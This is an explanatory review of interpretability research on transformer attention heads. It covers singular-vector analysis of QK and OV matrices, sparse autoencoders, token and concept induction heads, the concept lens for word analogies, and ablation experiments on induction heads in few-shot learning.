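In the toy model, $S$ fell during training as the singular vectors aligned, and it fell much further on tokens with a relevant feature than on tokens without one. The real-model test used checkpoints of Pythia-160M and 12 heads of its indirect-object circuit, including a previous-token head and three induction heads. By the end of training, one to four terms were typically enough. Most heads in GPT-2 small, tested on 128 sentences, also needed few terms.

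The low counts are weak evidence by themselves, because terms with opposite signs cancel. If the 64 terms were random numbers with an average of zero, and their sum were one standard deviation above zero, the four largest terms would usually be enough to reach that sum. A control for $S$ provides better evidence. When Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, $S$ no longer declined during Pythia's training. The sparsity therefore depends on the particular directions, not just on a few large singular values.

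In Pythia, the largest terms often belonged to the smallest singular values. This is possible because each term is the singular value multiplied by the two tokens' dot products with the corresponding singular vectors. A singular value of 1 with two dot products of 10 gives a term of 100, while a singular value of 10 with two dot products of 1 gives a term of only 10. Keeping only the components with the largest singular values may therefore remove the ones that determine a head's attention on actual text.

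In the toy model, when the head had only five dimensions but up to ten pairs of features to match, the most important pairs still got a component each. The least important pairs all shared the component with the smallest singular value. The head could not distinguish these pairs and could match a feature from one with a feature from another. If this also happens in Pythia, some of the components that contribute most to its attention may each represent several features.

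Not all of the 12 heads in the Pythia experiment showed strong sparsity. The experiment also used only one sentence, in which Simon and Andrew work at a restaurant and Simon gives someone a basketball. A head that compares token identities could use a few components for "Simon" and different ones for another name, so a low component count for one sentence does not mean the head uses few directions overall.

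Scores can also be sparse without alignment. Language model activations tend to cluster around certain directions, and a singular vector could follow one of these instead of a feature. Franco and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely for many singular vectors, because other studies have found interpretable ones. They did not examine individual features in real models themselves.

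Rotary position encoding, which Pythia uses, seems to be less of an obstacle here than it was for composition scores. In a version of the toy model with rotary encoding, the singular vectors of the QK matrix for distance zero still aligned with the features. Features whose effect did not depend on position were mostly in the parts of the query and key that rotate slowly, where distance makes little difference.

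### The gap between QK and OV matrices

Both the theorem and the test are about where heads attend. The theory does not cover the write directions of OV matrices, which are the source of the token lists and the inhibition signal.

Suppose a head should write a vector $z$ when it reads feature $x_1$, and nothing when it reads any other feature. The matrix with the smallest total squared error is $z\,(\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1)^T$. Its read direction is whitened, like the singular vectors of a QK matrix, but its write direction is exactly that of $z$. This suggests that, for a single feature, write directions should be at least as easy to interpret as read directions.

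If a head reads two features from perpendicular directions, its singular vectors line up with those features only if the vectors it writes for them are also perpendicular. Suppose a head reads "Monday" and "Friday" from perpendicular directions and writes two vectors of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.6, because both are weekdays. Its write directions are then the sum and the difference of these vectors (scaled to length one), with singular values of about 1.26 and 0.63. Ranking tokens along the first component would put both days at the top, and ranking them along the second would put "Monday" at one end and "Friday" at the other. The component of GPT-2 medium with fire at one end and ice at the other could have arisen this way. Such a list is easy to read even though neither of the component's singular vectors is a feature.

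Ahmad and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what individual components do in GPT-2 small, for both kinds of matrix. They gave every component of every attention head and feed-forward block a mask value between 0 and 1, and trained these values while keeping the model's weights fixed. The training objective rewarded predictions close to the original model's and penalised the sum of the mask values. In OV matrices, a mask value of 0 replaces a component's input with the input from a sentence that has a different answer, so the component still writes an output but has no useful information.

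On the indirect-object task, about 9% of the components matched the full model's output in 77% of cases, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. On the task of choosing between "he" and "she", 3% of the components gave an 86% match. On a year-comparison task, about 5% gave only a 33% match.

The mover heads' QK components turned out to have several functions. In head 9.6, the first component gives the first token of the text a score 20 to 25 times as high as those of later tokens. The seventh gives names positive scores and verbs such as "went" and "gave" negative ones. The 28th responds to names, usually more strongly at their first mention. In head 9.9, one component gives the second mention of a name a score 2.31 lower than the first, which helps the head avoid the repeated name. The alignment account would lead us to expect such different functions within one head. But many heads attend to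 the first token across many tasks, so the first component of head 9.6 may reflect a general property of the activations more than a feature of the text.

The evidence for OV matrices comes from a task in which the model had to add a pronoun to sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". Several write directions in late layers had token lists headed by "he" or "she". The one with by far the largest singular value, in head 11.7, writes feminine pronouns, but its mask value was almost zero. Its average activation was nearly the same in masculine and feminine sentences (0.755 and 0.774), so it didn't help the model choose between the pronouns. A component in head 10.9 had less than half that singular value, but its activation averaged −0.27 in masculine sentences and 0.65 in feminine ones, and it kept a mask value of 1. A component can therefore have a clear token list and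 a large singular value without mattering for a decision about those tokens.

Ahmad and colleagues then set the activity of the pronoun components to its average for the other gender. This changed 83.5% of the "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions to "he". They also report flipping predictions with perfect accuracy, but this required amplifying the components. At twice the normal strength, the swap changed all the "he" predictions and 67% of the "she" predictions, and at five times the strength it changed all of both. As with the "fire" component, this is a modest test, because the researchers added the change at the very end of the model. The result without amplification is more informative, and suggests that these components account for most of the choice in masculine sentences, while something else supports "she" in feminine ones.

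In a vision model, too, one write direction usually matches more than one concept. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decomposed the OV matrices in the last four layers of CLIP, which represents images and text in a shared space. For each write direction, they searched a large pool of phrases for a small set whose vectors add up to it. One set consists of "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases, and another includes "late december", "winterwear" and "winter buds".

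Listing only the closest phrases often missed part of a direction's meaning. A direction for "a red apple", for instance, might match only "red" or only "apple". Strengthening or weakening selected components also changed the model's behaviour, and could improve classification without retraining. However, the search gives a bonus to phrases that resemble those already chosen, so some of the explanations' coherence comes from the search itself.

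### Combining attention and output

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, put the two matrices into one account. They describe a head as a gated channel between two tokens. To raise the attention score, the current token must point along a query-side singular vector and the attended token along the key-side vector with the same number, like a key and a lock. The read directions of the OV matrix then determine how much the head writes. For an attended vector $x$, the length of the output before multiplying by the attention weight is

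$$\sqrt{\sum_j \omega_j^2\, (v_j \cdot x)^2},$$

where $\omega_j$ are the singular values of the OV matrix and $v_j$ its read directions. The write directions affect where the output goes but not how large it is.

This formula rewrites a head's computation exactly, except that it leaves out rotary encoding. It would also hold for a head with random weights, so it can't show that the singular vectors are meaningful. To test whether they are, Cho and colleagues used an automatic method that looks for text on which a direction is active and has a language model describe what the examples have in common. They applied it to the top three singular vectors of each of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B.

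One head in layer 11 has a query-side vector described as "festivals, particularly Christmas", and the matching key-side vector responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. Two of the head's read directions concern Christmas and Halloween. The head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween", and Cho and colleagues suggest that it copies the meaning of Halloween to the later word. When they set the singular value of this one QK component to zero, that attention weakened. Another of the head's QK components concerns places, so a single name for the head would be misleading.

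The descriptions are weaker evidence than the ablation. Cho and colleagues point out that automatic methods also produce plausible descriptions of random directions, so they draw no conclusion from high scores. Many singular vectors scored zero, which means the description did not predict where the direction was active. They also acknowledge that one singular vector may represent several features, and that one feature may be spread across several singular vectors.

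They also found that words with more specific meanings, such as the names of famous people, tend to point more strongly along the top key-side and read directions. This helps explain why such words pass on more information. It also suggests that some leading singular vectors partly measure how informative a word is in general, a much broader property than the features in the toy model.

### Sparse autoencoders and the number of features

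A head in GPT-2 small may use more features than its 64 components can separate, which is why a reader of Millidge and Black's post suggested sparse coding. Sparse autoencoders do this by learning a large dictionary of overlapping directions from a model's activations and representing each activation as a sum of only a few of them.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers. They concatenated the outputs of all the heads in a layer before multiplying by $W_O$, so they could see how much of each learned direction came from each head. In GPT-2 small, typically no more than about 20 directions were active at a time, and replacing a layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved at least three quarters of the layer's effect on the loss. They judged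 about 80% of a small random sample of directions interpretable.

One feature in a two-layer model meant "the next token is 'board' by induction". It was active on the second occurrence of a word that "board" had followed earlier. In a million tokens, it missed 68 cases that fitted this pattern, but "board" was clearly the wrong continuation in these, often because another token was a more likely continuation. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features like this for other tokens. At least 450 of those in the two-layer model came mainly from a single induction head. A complete set might need one feature for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

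When there are more features than singular vectors, each feature cannot have its own. If the features' directions were random in a 64-dimensional space, a typical one would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.33 with the nearest singular vector. Every token would then be a mixture of many singular vectors, each of which would also respond to many other tokens.

The two methods differ in other ways too:

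| | Singular vectors | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from | Nothing; computed from a head's weights | The model's activations on a large amount of text |
| Number of directions | At most 64 per head in GPT-2 small | Chosen by the researchers, often thousands |
| Angles between them | Always perpendicular | Any |
| Reproducible | Yes, unless singular values are equal | Similar training data can give different directions |

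The number of features the autoencoder finds is not definitive either. It may split one operation, "copy whichever token the head attends to", into hundreds of separate induction features, even though a single matrix can carry out that operation for all tokens. In that case, the features are different points in one subspace for token identity. This fits the bridge subspace, in which heads seem to match tokens along many directions at once.

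Other roles of a head can be separate. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most specific to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. They also found that some induction heads respond mainly to long matching passages and others to short ones, a difference that the label "induction head" doesn't capture.

Singular vectors are therefore useful candidates when a head detects a few signals of clearly different strength, as seems to be the case for the inhibition signal. The whole list is worth examining, including components with small singular values, and testing whether a candidate matters requires changing it in the running model. A list of single vectors is the wrong way to describe the identity of a copied token, even if some of the vectors are readable, and it makes more sense to examine what the subspace as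 a whole contains.

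## Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy word meanings in Llama-2-7B

Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, splits the word "cardinals" into the tokens "card" and "inals", neither of which is related to the word's meaning. The model could copy the word token by token, or it could copy the meaning of the whole word and then spell it out. Feucht, Todd and colleagues found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) that it can do both, mostly with different heads. Token induction heads copy exact tokens, like the induction heads described so far. Concept induction heads copy the meanings of whole words.

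The title refers to a theory that people reading aloud sound out unfamiliar words from their letters but recognise familiar words whole. People with deep dyslexia, which can follow a stroke, still understand what they read but may say "parrot" when they see "canary".

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. Each head has 128 dimensions, and the residual stream has 4,096. Feucht and colleagues also studied Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

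### Two copying scores

*Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026) explains the search for these heads with two prompts. The first is "I hear the cardinals! I hear the", which the model should continue with "card". The second also ends in "I hear the" but doesn't contain "cardinals". The researchers take one head's output at the final "the" of the first prompt and insert it at the final "the" of the second. If "card" becomes more likely, the head was copying something about "cardinals".

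To test whether the head was copying more than "card", they leave the patch in place, add "card" to the second prompt and measure the probability of "inals". That probability should rise if the head moved the whole word, but not if it moved only the token "card".

Let $x'$ be the second prompt, $p$ the model's normal probability and $p_h$ its probability after patching head $h$ at the end of $x'$. The two scores are averages over many prompts of

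$$\text{token copying: } p_h(r_1 \mid x') - p(r_1 \mid x'), \qquad \text{concept copying: } p_h(c_2 \mid x', c_1) - p(c_2 \mid x', c_1).$$

Here $r_1$ is the first token of a random sequence, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the first two tokens of a real word or name. The token score uses random sequences because either kind of head could raise the probability of "card". A head that copies several arbitrary tokens at once would also get a high concept score, so Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the second token of random sequences and found it weaker than for real words.

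Single heads have tiny effects. In Llama-2-7B, head 14.1 has the highest concept copying score, about ten times that of the next head, but it raises the probability of the second token by only 0.0011. One reason is that the patched information is at "the", and a later head must move it to "card" before it can affect the prediction. A head in the last layer must therefore have a concept copying score of zero, whatever it copies. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but they don't show that a head matters.

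Heads with high token scores generally did not have high concept scores. The two scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B. But each model had a few heads that seemed to copy both tokens and word meanings.

### Attending to the next token or the end of the next word

The two kinds of head also tend to attend to different tokens. At the second "the" in the example, a token head attends to "card", the token right after the first "the", while a concept head attends to "inals", the last token of "cardinals".

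A word's last token is the natural place to look for its meaning. At "card", the model has not yet processed "inals", so the word could still be "cardinals" or "cardiology". Earlier studies also found that models assemble the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token.

Feucht and colleagues found that, across heads, attention to the next token correlated with the token copying score, and attention to the last token of the next word correlated with the concept copying score. Both correlations were noisy but about equally strong, so attention patterns indicate concept heads roughly as well as they indicate token heads. However, the standard test for induction heads, which measures attention to the next token in repeated random sequences, can miss a concept head entirely, because random tokens form no words and concept heads attend further ahead.

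### What fails without each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues used numbered lists to test what the heads are for. A prompt gives ten French words, then the English translations of the first nine, and ends with "10." The model has to find the tenth French word and translate it. In other versions, it has to give a synonym or an antonym, capitalise the word, or copy it unchanged. The items to copy are either English words or meaningless combinations of tokens such as "ence Camer".

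The researchers mean-ablated increasing numbers of heads, starting with the highest-scoring. In Llama-2-7B, removing token heads quickly destroyed the copying of nonsense, while performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms declined much more slowly. Removing concept heads had the opposite effect. Neither ablation did much harm to the copying of English words, presumably because either kind of head can do this alone.

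Each ablation harms one kind of task and spares the other, which is strong evidence that the two kinds of head do different jobs. General damage to the model would not produce this pattern. The result doesn't show that concept heads translate by themselves, because removing function-vector heads, which encode the task, also stops translation.

The division between token heads and concept heads depends partly on how many tokens a word has. Removing concept heads did less damage to translation when the French words were single tokens, so token heads may carry some meaning in these cases. A single token can identify a whole word. The two kinds of head were easier to tell apart with words of two or three tokens.

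The two kinds of head were less clearly separated in the other models. Llama-3-8B seemed to use both kinds for capitalisation. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept heads also reduced the copying of nonsense, and the two rankings shared more of their top-scoring heads than in the Llama models.

Pythia-6.9B fits the account least well. Removing its token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, although capitalisation and the copying of English words held up fairly well. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of copying may still be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. Pythia's training checkpoints can't be used to test this, because they don't go beyond that amount of training.

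### Paraphrasing instead of copying

Removing token heads can make Llama-2-7B paraphrase running text instead of copying it. Feucht and colleagues gave the model a sentence to repeat, in which a commentator rereads his notes on a poet "not without pleasure". The intact model copied it exactly. With the top 32 token heads removed, the model left out the mention of pleasure, changed "in many cases" to "many times" and reordered the rest, but kept most of the meaning.

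Llama-3-8B did something similar with computer code. The original was a loop that collects every second item of a list, and after the ablation the model rewrote it as a single line in a different style. It was the only one of the four models whose rewritten code was equivalent to the original.

In the other models, the meaning suffered as well. OLMo-2-7B's paraphrase said that the commentator reread the poet's lines instead of his own comments, and Pythia's was poor until the researchers reduced the number of removed heads to 16 and supplied more of the sentence. Given a numbered list of English words, Llama-2-7B produced sentences that used some of the words, while OLMo and Pythia copied none of them. Because the paraphrases are a few chosen examples, they show that the models can copy meaning without exact wording, but not how reliably they do so.

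### Testing whether the copied meaning belongs to a language

If concept heads copy meaning, their output should be much the same for "waxwing" (a bird) as for its Russian translation. Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving the heads' outputs between two translation prompts.

In one case, the first prompt gives five examples and then the Spanish word "niño" (child) to translate into Italian. The second prompt has a different word to translate from Japanese into Chinese. The researchers took the outputs of the concept heads at the end of the first prompt and inserted them at the end of the second, repeating the patch for each token the model generated. The model produced "孩子", the Chinese word for "child". It should have produced Italian if the heads had been carrying an Italian word.

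The patch worked best with the top 80 concept heads, about 8% of the heads in Llama-2-7B. According to Feucht, the model then gave the patched word in Chinese almost 40% of the time, close to its normal accuracy translating from Japanese to Chinese. Similar experiments with Llama-3-8B and two more sets of languages also changed the meaning of the answer, to varying degrees.

The concept heads' output therefore contains a meaning that the rest of the model can express in another language. The output may still contain some trace of the original language, which the second prompt could override because it strongly indicates Chinese. Feucht and colleagues expect the representations to be biased towards English, the main language of the training text.

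Evidence from training also suggests that literal copying and translation rely on partly different mechanisms. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, without deliberately including translated texts, and saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens. After 9.5 billion tokens, the model could repeat a word with 94.1% accuracy, but when asked to translate, it copied the word instead in up to 56.3% of its answers.

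The model first translated words that share no tokens with their translations after about 11 billion training tokens, and copying errors then began to decline. Its average translation accuracy eventually reached 32.1%. Some errors combined copying and translation. When asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French, the model gave "irréparable", a French word that begins with the copied token "irr" but has the wrong meaning.

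Körner and colleagues interpret this as token copying followed by a more general mechanism based on shared meaning. That order fits the distinction between token and concept heads. But words that share tokens are also likely to come from related languages, so shared tokens may not be the only reason the model learned to translate them sooner.

### Adding up the OV matrices of 80 heads

To see what the concept heads extract from a word, Feucht and colleagues added the OV matrices of the top concept heads $C$:

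$$L = \sum_{h \in C} W_{OV}^{(h)}.$$

The researchers call this matrix, $L$, the concept lens. If all the heads were in one layer and gave their full attention to the same position, multiplying the vector there by $L$ would give exactly the sum of their outputs. But the heads come from different layers, and each layer normally reads a different version of the residual stream. The lens instead applies all the heads to a vector from a single layer. The researchers justify this partly by earlier evidence that middle-layer representations are similar enough to be interchangeable.

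Multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix gives a list of tokens, as in the analysis of singular vectors, but here the list reflects what one word means in its context. For the token "inals" in "cardinals", the lens gave tokens related to sport, Catholicism or birds, depending on which kind of cardinals the prompt was about.

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) then tested the lens on word analogies. The idea goes back to word2vec, a 2013 method that represents each word as a vector. If the difference between the vectors for a capital and its country is the same for every country, then Athens − Greece + China should give Beijing.

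Whole hidden states are not well suited to this, because they contain much more than geography. A representation of "Athens" may include its spelling and first letter, which have nothing to do with its being a capital. Here is an example with invented numbers, one each for the country, for whether the word names a capital, and for spelling:

| Word | Country | Capital | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
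| Athens | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Greece | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| China | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Beijing | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Athens − Greece + China | 4 | 2 | 7 |

The result has exactly the right country and capital values, but its distance from Beijing is 6 because of the spelling. China is closer, at 3.6, so the nearest word is the wrong one. If a lens multiplies the spelling by 0.1 and leaves the other numbers unchanged, the distance to Beijing shrinks to 0.6 and the distance to China to 2.0, which makes Beijing the nearest word.

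For the test, the researchers put the same phrase, such as "She travelled to", before every word and took the residual stream vector at the word's last token. They multiplied each vector by the lens, did the arithmetic and checked whether the result was closer to the correct word than to any other word in that task. They compared the concept lens with raw vectors, a sum over all the model's heads, and a token lens made from the top 80 token heads.

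The concept lens reached 80% accuracy on country capitals, about as good as the model's own answers after five examples. Raw vectors reached 47%. The token lens was better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Feucht and colleagues report that its accuracy on these was about 80%, compared with about 30% for raw vectors.

Both lenses combine 80 heads from the same model, so summing many OV matrices can't alone explain why the token lens helps with spelling and the other with meaning. Some tasks fit this distinction especially well. For example, both lenses could form the plural of a noun, which changes its meaning as well as its spelling, but only the token lens could turn "search" into "searches", where the ending mostly reflects grammatical agreement.

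Adverbs, comparatives and superlatives were exceptions, with the sum of all heads doing at least as well as the specialised lenses. Verb forms that seem easy were also harder than capitals, relative to how well the model does with five examples. When an analogy failed, the nearest word was often one of the three used in the calculation, as in the invented example.

Other failures follow from the arithmetic. For opposites, the same vector would have to take "possible" to "impossible" and "impossible" back to "possible". That vector would equal its own negative, so it would have to be zero, and the two words would need the same representation. Tasks in which many words share one answer, such as giving a word's first letter, are also hard to express as adding one constant vector.

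### What the top 256 components show

A single head's OV matrix has rank at most 128. The lens adds 80 of these matrices, and 80 × 128 = 10,240 is more than enough to span all 4,096 dimensions. The sum is full-rank, so it doesn't discard any direction completely. Feucht acknowledges that the lens therefore can't be a projection onto a true semantic subspace, although it was originally described as one.

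Each lens may behave much like a low-rank matrix. To test this, Feucht and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of each lens, kept the components with the largest singular values and set the rest to zero. Accuracy on the tested analogies stayed about the same with as few as 256 of the 4,096 components.

The reason is in how the lens changes distances. If $z$ is the difference between the calculated vector and a candidate word, then after the transformation its squared length is

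$$\lVert Lz \rVert^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\, (v_k \cdot z)^2,$$

where $v_k$ are the read directions of the lens. A component with a small singular value contributes little, so removing it rarely changes which word is nearest. The spelling in the invented example had a factor of 0.1, and reducing it to zero would make almost no difference. Removing the weak components did not improve accuracy either, which suggests that the lens had already made them too small to interfere.

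The result does not show that the 80 heads share a set of 256 features across layers, because it would also be possible if they shared nothing. Suppose each head had three strong read directions, perpendicular to those of every other head, and wrote to separate directions too. The lens would then have 240 strong components, and 256 would be enough to include them all.

The test is also not very demanding. Even projecting the transformed vectors onto 256 random dimensions would typically change their squared distances by only about 9%, apart from an overall rescaling, and that will often leave the nearest word unchanged. The sum of all heads also stayed accurate after the same reduction in components, so needing few components is not special to concept or token heads.

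Rotating the lens's output doesn't change the distances between words, so the formula contains no write directions. The analogies therefore show which differences between words the combined heads emphasise, but not which directions in the residual stream they write to. Feucht and colleagues speculate that later feed-forward blocks have learned to work in the concept heads' output space, for example to turn a country into its capital, but the analogy experiment can't test this.

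The better evidence for sharing is that a vector from one layer becomes more useful after passing through the sum of heads from many layers. This would be unlikely if the layers represented meaning in unrelated ways. However, a few heads with large weights, or heads close to the chosen layer, could produce most of the effect. Comparing the strongest read directions of individual heads, as researchers did for the keys in the bridge subspace, would show whether they overlap.

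### Induction over features

Concept heads copy something more abstract than a token, while some induction heads match on something abstract and then copy quite literally. Researchers at Anthropic found examples of such induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku by expressing attention scores in terms of features.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, first used sparse autoencoders to write the vector at each position as a sum of features. If $f_m$ are the feature directions, and $a_m$ and $b_n$ the strengths of the features at the current and attended positions, the attention score becomes

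$$\sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\, f_m^T W_{QK} f_n$$

plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Singular value decomposition pairs each query-side direction with exactly one key-side direction, but here any two features can interact. A large term means that one feature at the current token makes the head attend to another feature elsewhere.

In their example, a text mentions a visit to "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". Claude continues with "Sally", as an induction head would predict. At the second "Aunt", the relevant heads' queries matched names in general and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from these heads' keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

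This intervention is better evidence than a list of large terms, but it required changing about 3–10% of the model's heads because other heads compensated for the changes. When the researchers froze the attention of those other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

Literal and looser matching can occur together. If the text first mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary", one pair of features matches "Mary" with "the token after Mary". Another pair matches the idea of an aunt's or uncle's name at both positions. The two pairs contribute almost independently, so even this simple case involves at least two directions.

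Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found looser matching in other heads using *HeadVis*, a tool for examining attention heads on a wide range of text. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not occurred before, so an exact match is impossible. The largest term in the attention score pairs a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after the same sound.

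The head then copies the literal token. Its OV matrix reads the feature "this token is a line break" and writes the feature "the next token is a line break", as an ordinary copying head would. Luger and colleagues therefore describe looser matching as induction over features instead of tokens. Ordinary induction is the case where the feature is "the current token is X" and the head attends to the token after X.

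They found similar heads that match opposites, words across languages, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". Induction heads in early layers mostly matched exact tokens, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely. The explanation of the rhyming head rests on attributions like these for particular examples, without an intervention like the one for Aunt Sally.

The QK matrix determines how loosely a head matches, and the OV matrix determines whether it copies meaning. These are separate properties, and calling both "fuzzy" induction would hide the difference. A concept head can copy a word's meaning after an exact match, as in the "cardinals" example, while the rhyming head copies the exact token after a looser match.

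Luger and colleagues also re-examined a head in Claude that earlier work had found to select the answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions, and it seemed to copy whatever content the model had marked as relevant. Their best guess is that this is one general behaviour that needs many directions, but they examined only a handful of examples in detail. Concept heads, too, could have broader roles than those seen with word lists and translation prompts.

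## What removing induction heads does to few-shot learning

If induction heads can match similar text, not just exact repeats, they could do much of few-shot learning. At the end of a prompt with worked examples, a head could attend to the label of a similar example and copy it into the answer. Researchers have tested this directly by removing induction heads from trained models and measuring how far few-shot accuracy falls. They reached opposite conclusions, and later evidence only partly explains why.

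### Removing one head in a hundred

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score, then mean-ablated the top 1% and the top 3% (about 10 and 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B). As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

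They began with artificial tasks that a model can solve only by using the examples. In one, the string "X H X H" has the label "Foo" because it repeats a pair of letters, and "Z E W F" has the label "Bar" because it has no pattern. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". If the query was "mango shark", "mango monkey" could not be one of the examples, so the model had to match categories and not just words. These are Llama-3-8B's accuracies in per cent:

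| Task (examples in the prompt) | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters (10) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursive letters, such as V D D D (10) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Word pairs, two classes (10) | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, four classes (20) | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

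Chance accuracy is 50% with two classes and 25% with four. On the repetition task, removing about ten induction heads therefore eliminated three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing, while removing ten random heads eliminated about an eighth. The effects were similar but smaller in InternLM2-20B, whose accuracy on the same task fell from 88.1% to 73.4% without the top 1% of induction heads and to 86.9% without random heads.

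Crosbie and Shutova measured how much a model gains on ordinary language tasks from ten examples compared with none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores reduced this gain by 63.8% on a task about subjective and objective sentences, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%. On film reviews, removing the induction heads reduced the gain by 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. The exception was hate speech detection, where removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones. But when "Foo" and "Bar" replaced the usual labels "Yes" and "No", removing induction heads lowered accuracy by around 20% on that task too.

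A head with a high induction score may also do other things, so the researchers left the heads in place and only blocked them from attending to tokens that followed earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one, such as the labels after earlier colons. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this pattern in 3% of heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task to 58.7%, not much better than the 51.5% after removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking lowered accuracy more than removal did, to 61.2% compared with 72.5%. One possible reason is that attention weights must sum to one, so a blocked head attends to other tokens and may add misleading information, whereas mean ablation only replaces the head's output with an average.

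### Replacing familiar labels with symbols

Song and colleagues found that the effect of removing induction heads can depend on the labels alone. They gave models statements that assigned objects to the categories sport, plant and animal, and then a new object to classify. Then they replaced the category names with arbitrary symbols. They removed the 50 heads with the strongest induction attention from each of several models with roughly 7 to 11 billion parameters.

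The models still performed well with the ordinary names, but with symbols, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads did. The same contrast appeared in the indirect-object task when symbols replaced the people's names. Song and colleagues suggest that the models can use memorised facts in the ordinary version. A model has already learned in training that an oak is a plant, so the examples only have to show that the task is to name the category. But it can learn which symbol stands for plants only from the prompt.

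They also tested mathematical word problems from GSM8K, with ten worked solutions in each prompt. For a second test, they built templates from 12 of these problems, with random numbers and with symbols such as "@%" for names and objects. The table gives accuracy after removing different numbers of induction heads or random heads:

| Model and test | Kind of head removed | None removed | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
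|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | Induction | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | Random | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-70B, symbols | Induction | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-70B, symbols | Random | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | Induction | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | Random | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
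| Llama-3-70B, symbols | Induction | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-70B, symbols | Random | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Each 70B model has 5,120 heads, so 250 is about 5% of them. Removing the first 100 induction heads did not lower Llama-3-70B's accuracy, which suggests that many of them are redundant. With 150 removed, its accuracy fell sharply with symbols but hardly at all on the original problems.

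These results show that step-by-step arithmetic depends on heads with strong induction attention, but they are weaker evidence that learning from examples does. A written solution reuses numbers from the question and from its own earlier steps, and Song and colleagues suggest that the models need induction heads for this copying. A model with these heads removed could therefore fail even if it had learned the task from the ten examples.

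### The function-vector score

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, a rival explanation for few-shot learning. The outputs of function-vector heads supply the information in a function vector, which is a summary of a task that can be extracted from a model's activations. If researchers add the function vector for "give the opposite word" to the residual stream of a prompt without useful examples, the model tends to answer with opposites.

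To find them, Yin and Steinhardt used a method that Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for a task $t$ and average the output of head $h$. Call the average $\bar{h}_t$.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples of a prompt, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold". Call the result $\tilde{x}$.
3. Replace the head's output on $\tilde{x}$ with $\bar{h}_t$ and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises.

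The function-vector score is the average, over prompts and tasks, of

$$p(y \mid \tilde{x},\; h \leftarrow \bar{h}_t) - p(y \mid \tilde{x}).$$

Suppose the query is "big" and the model gives "small" a probability of 0.05 after the shuffled examples. If inserting one head's average output raises this to 0.09, the head scores 0.04 on that prompt. The average comes from prompts with many different queries, so it contains little specific to "big" or "small". A head that raises the probability of "small" this way must be supplying information about the task.

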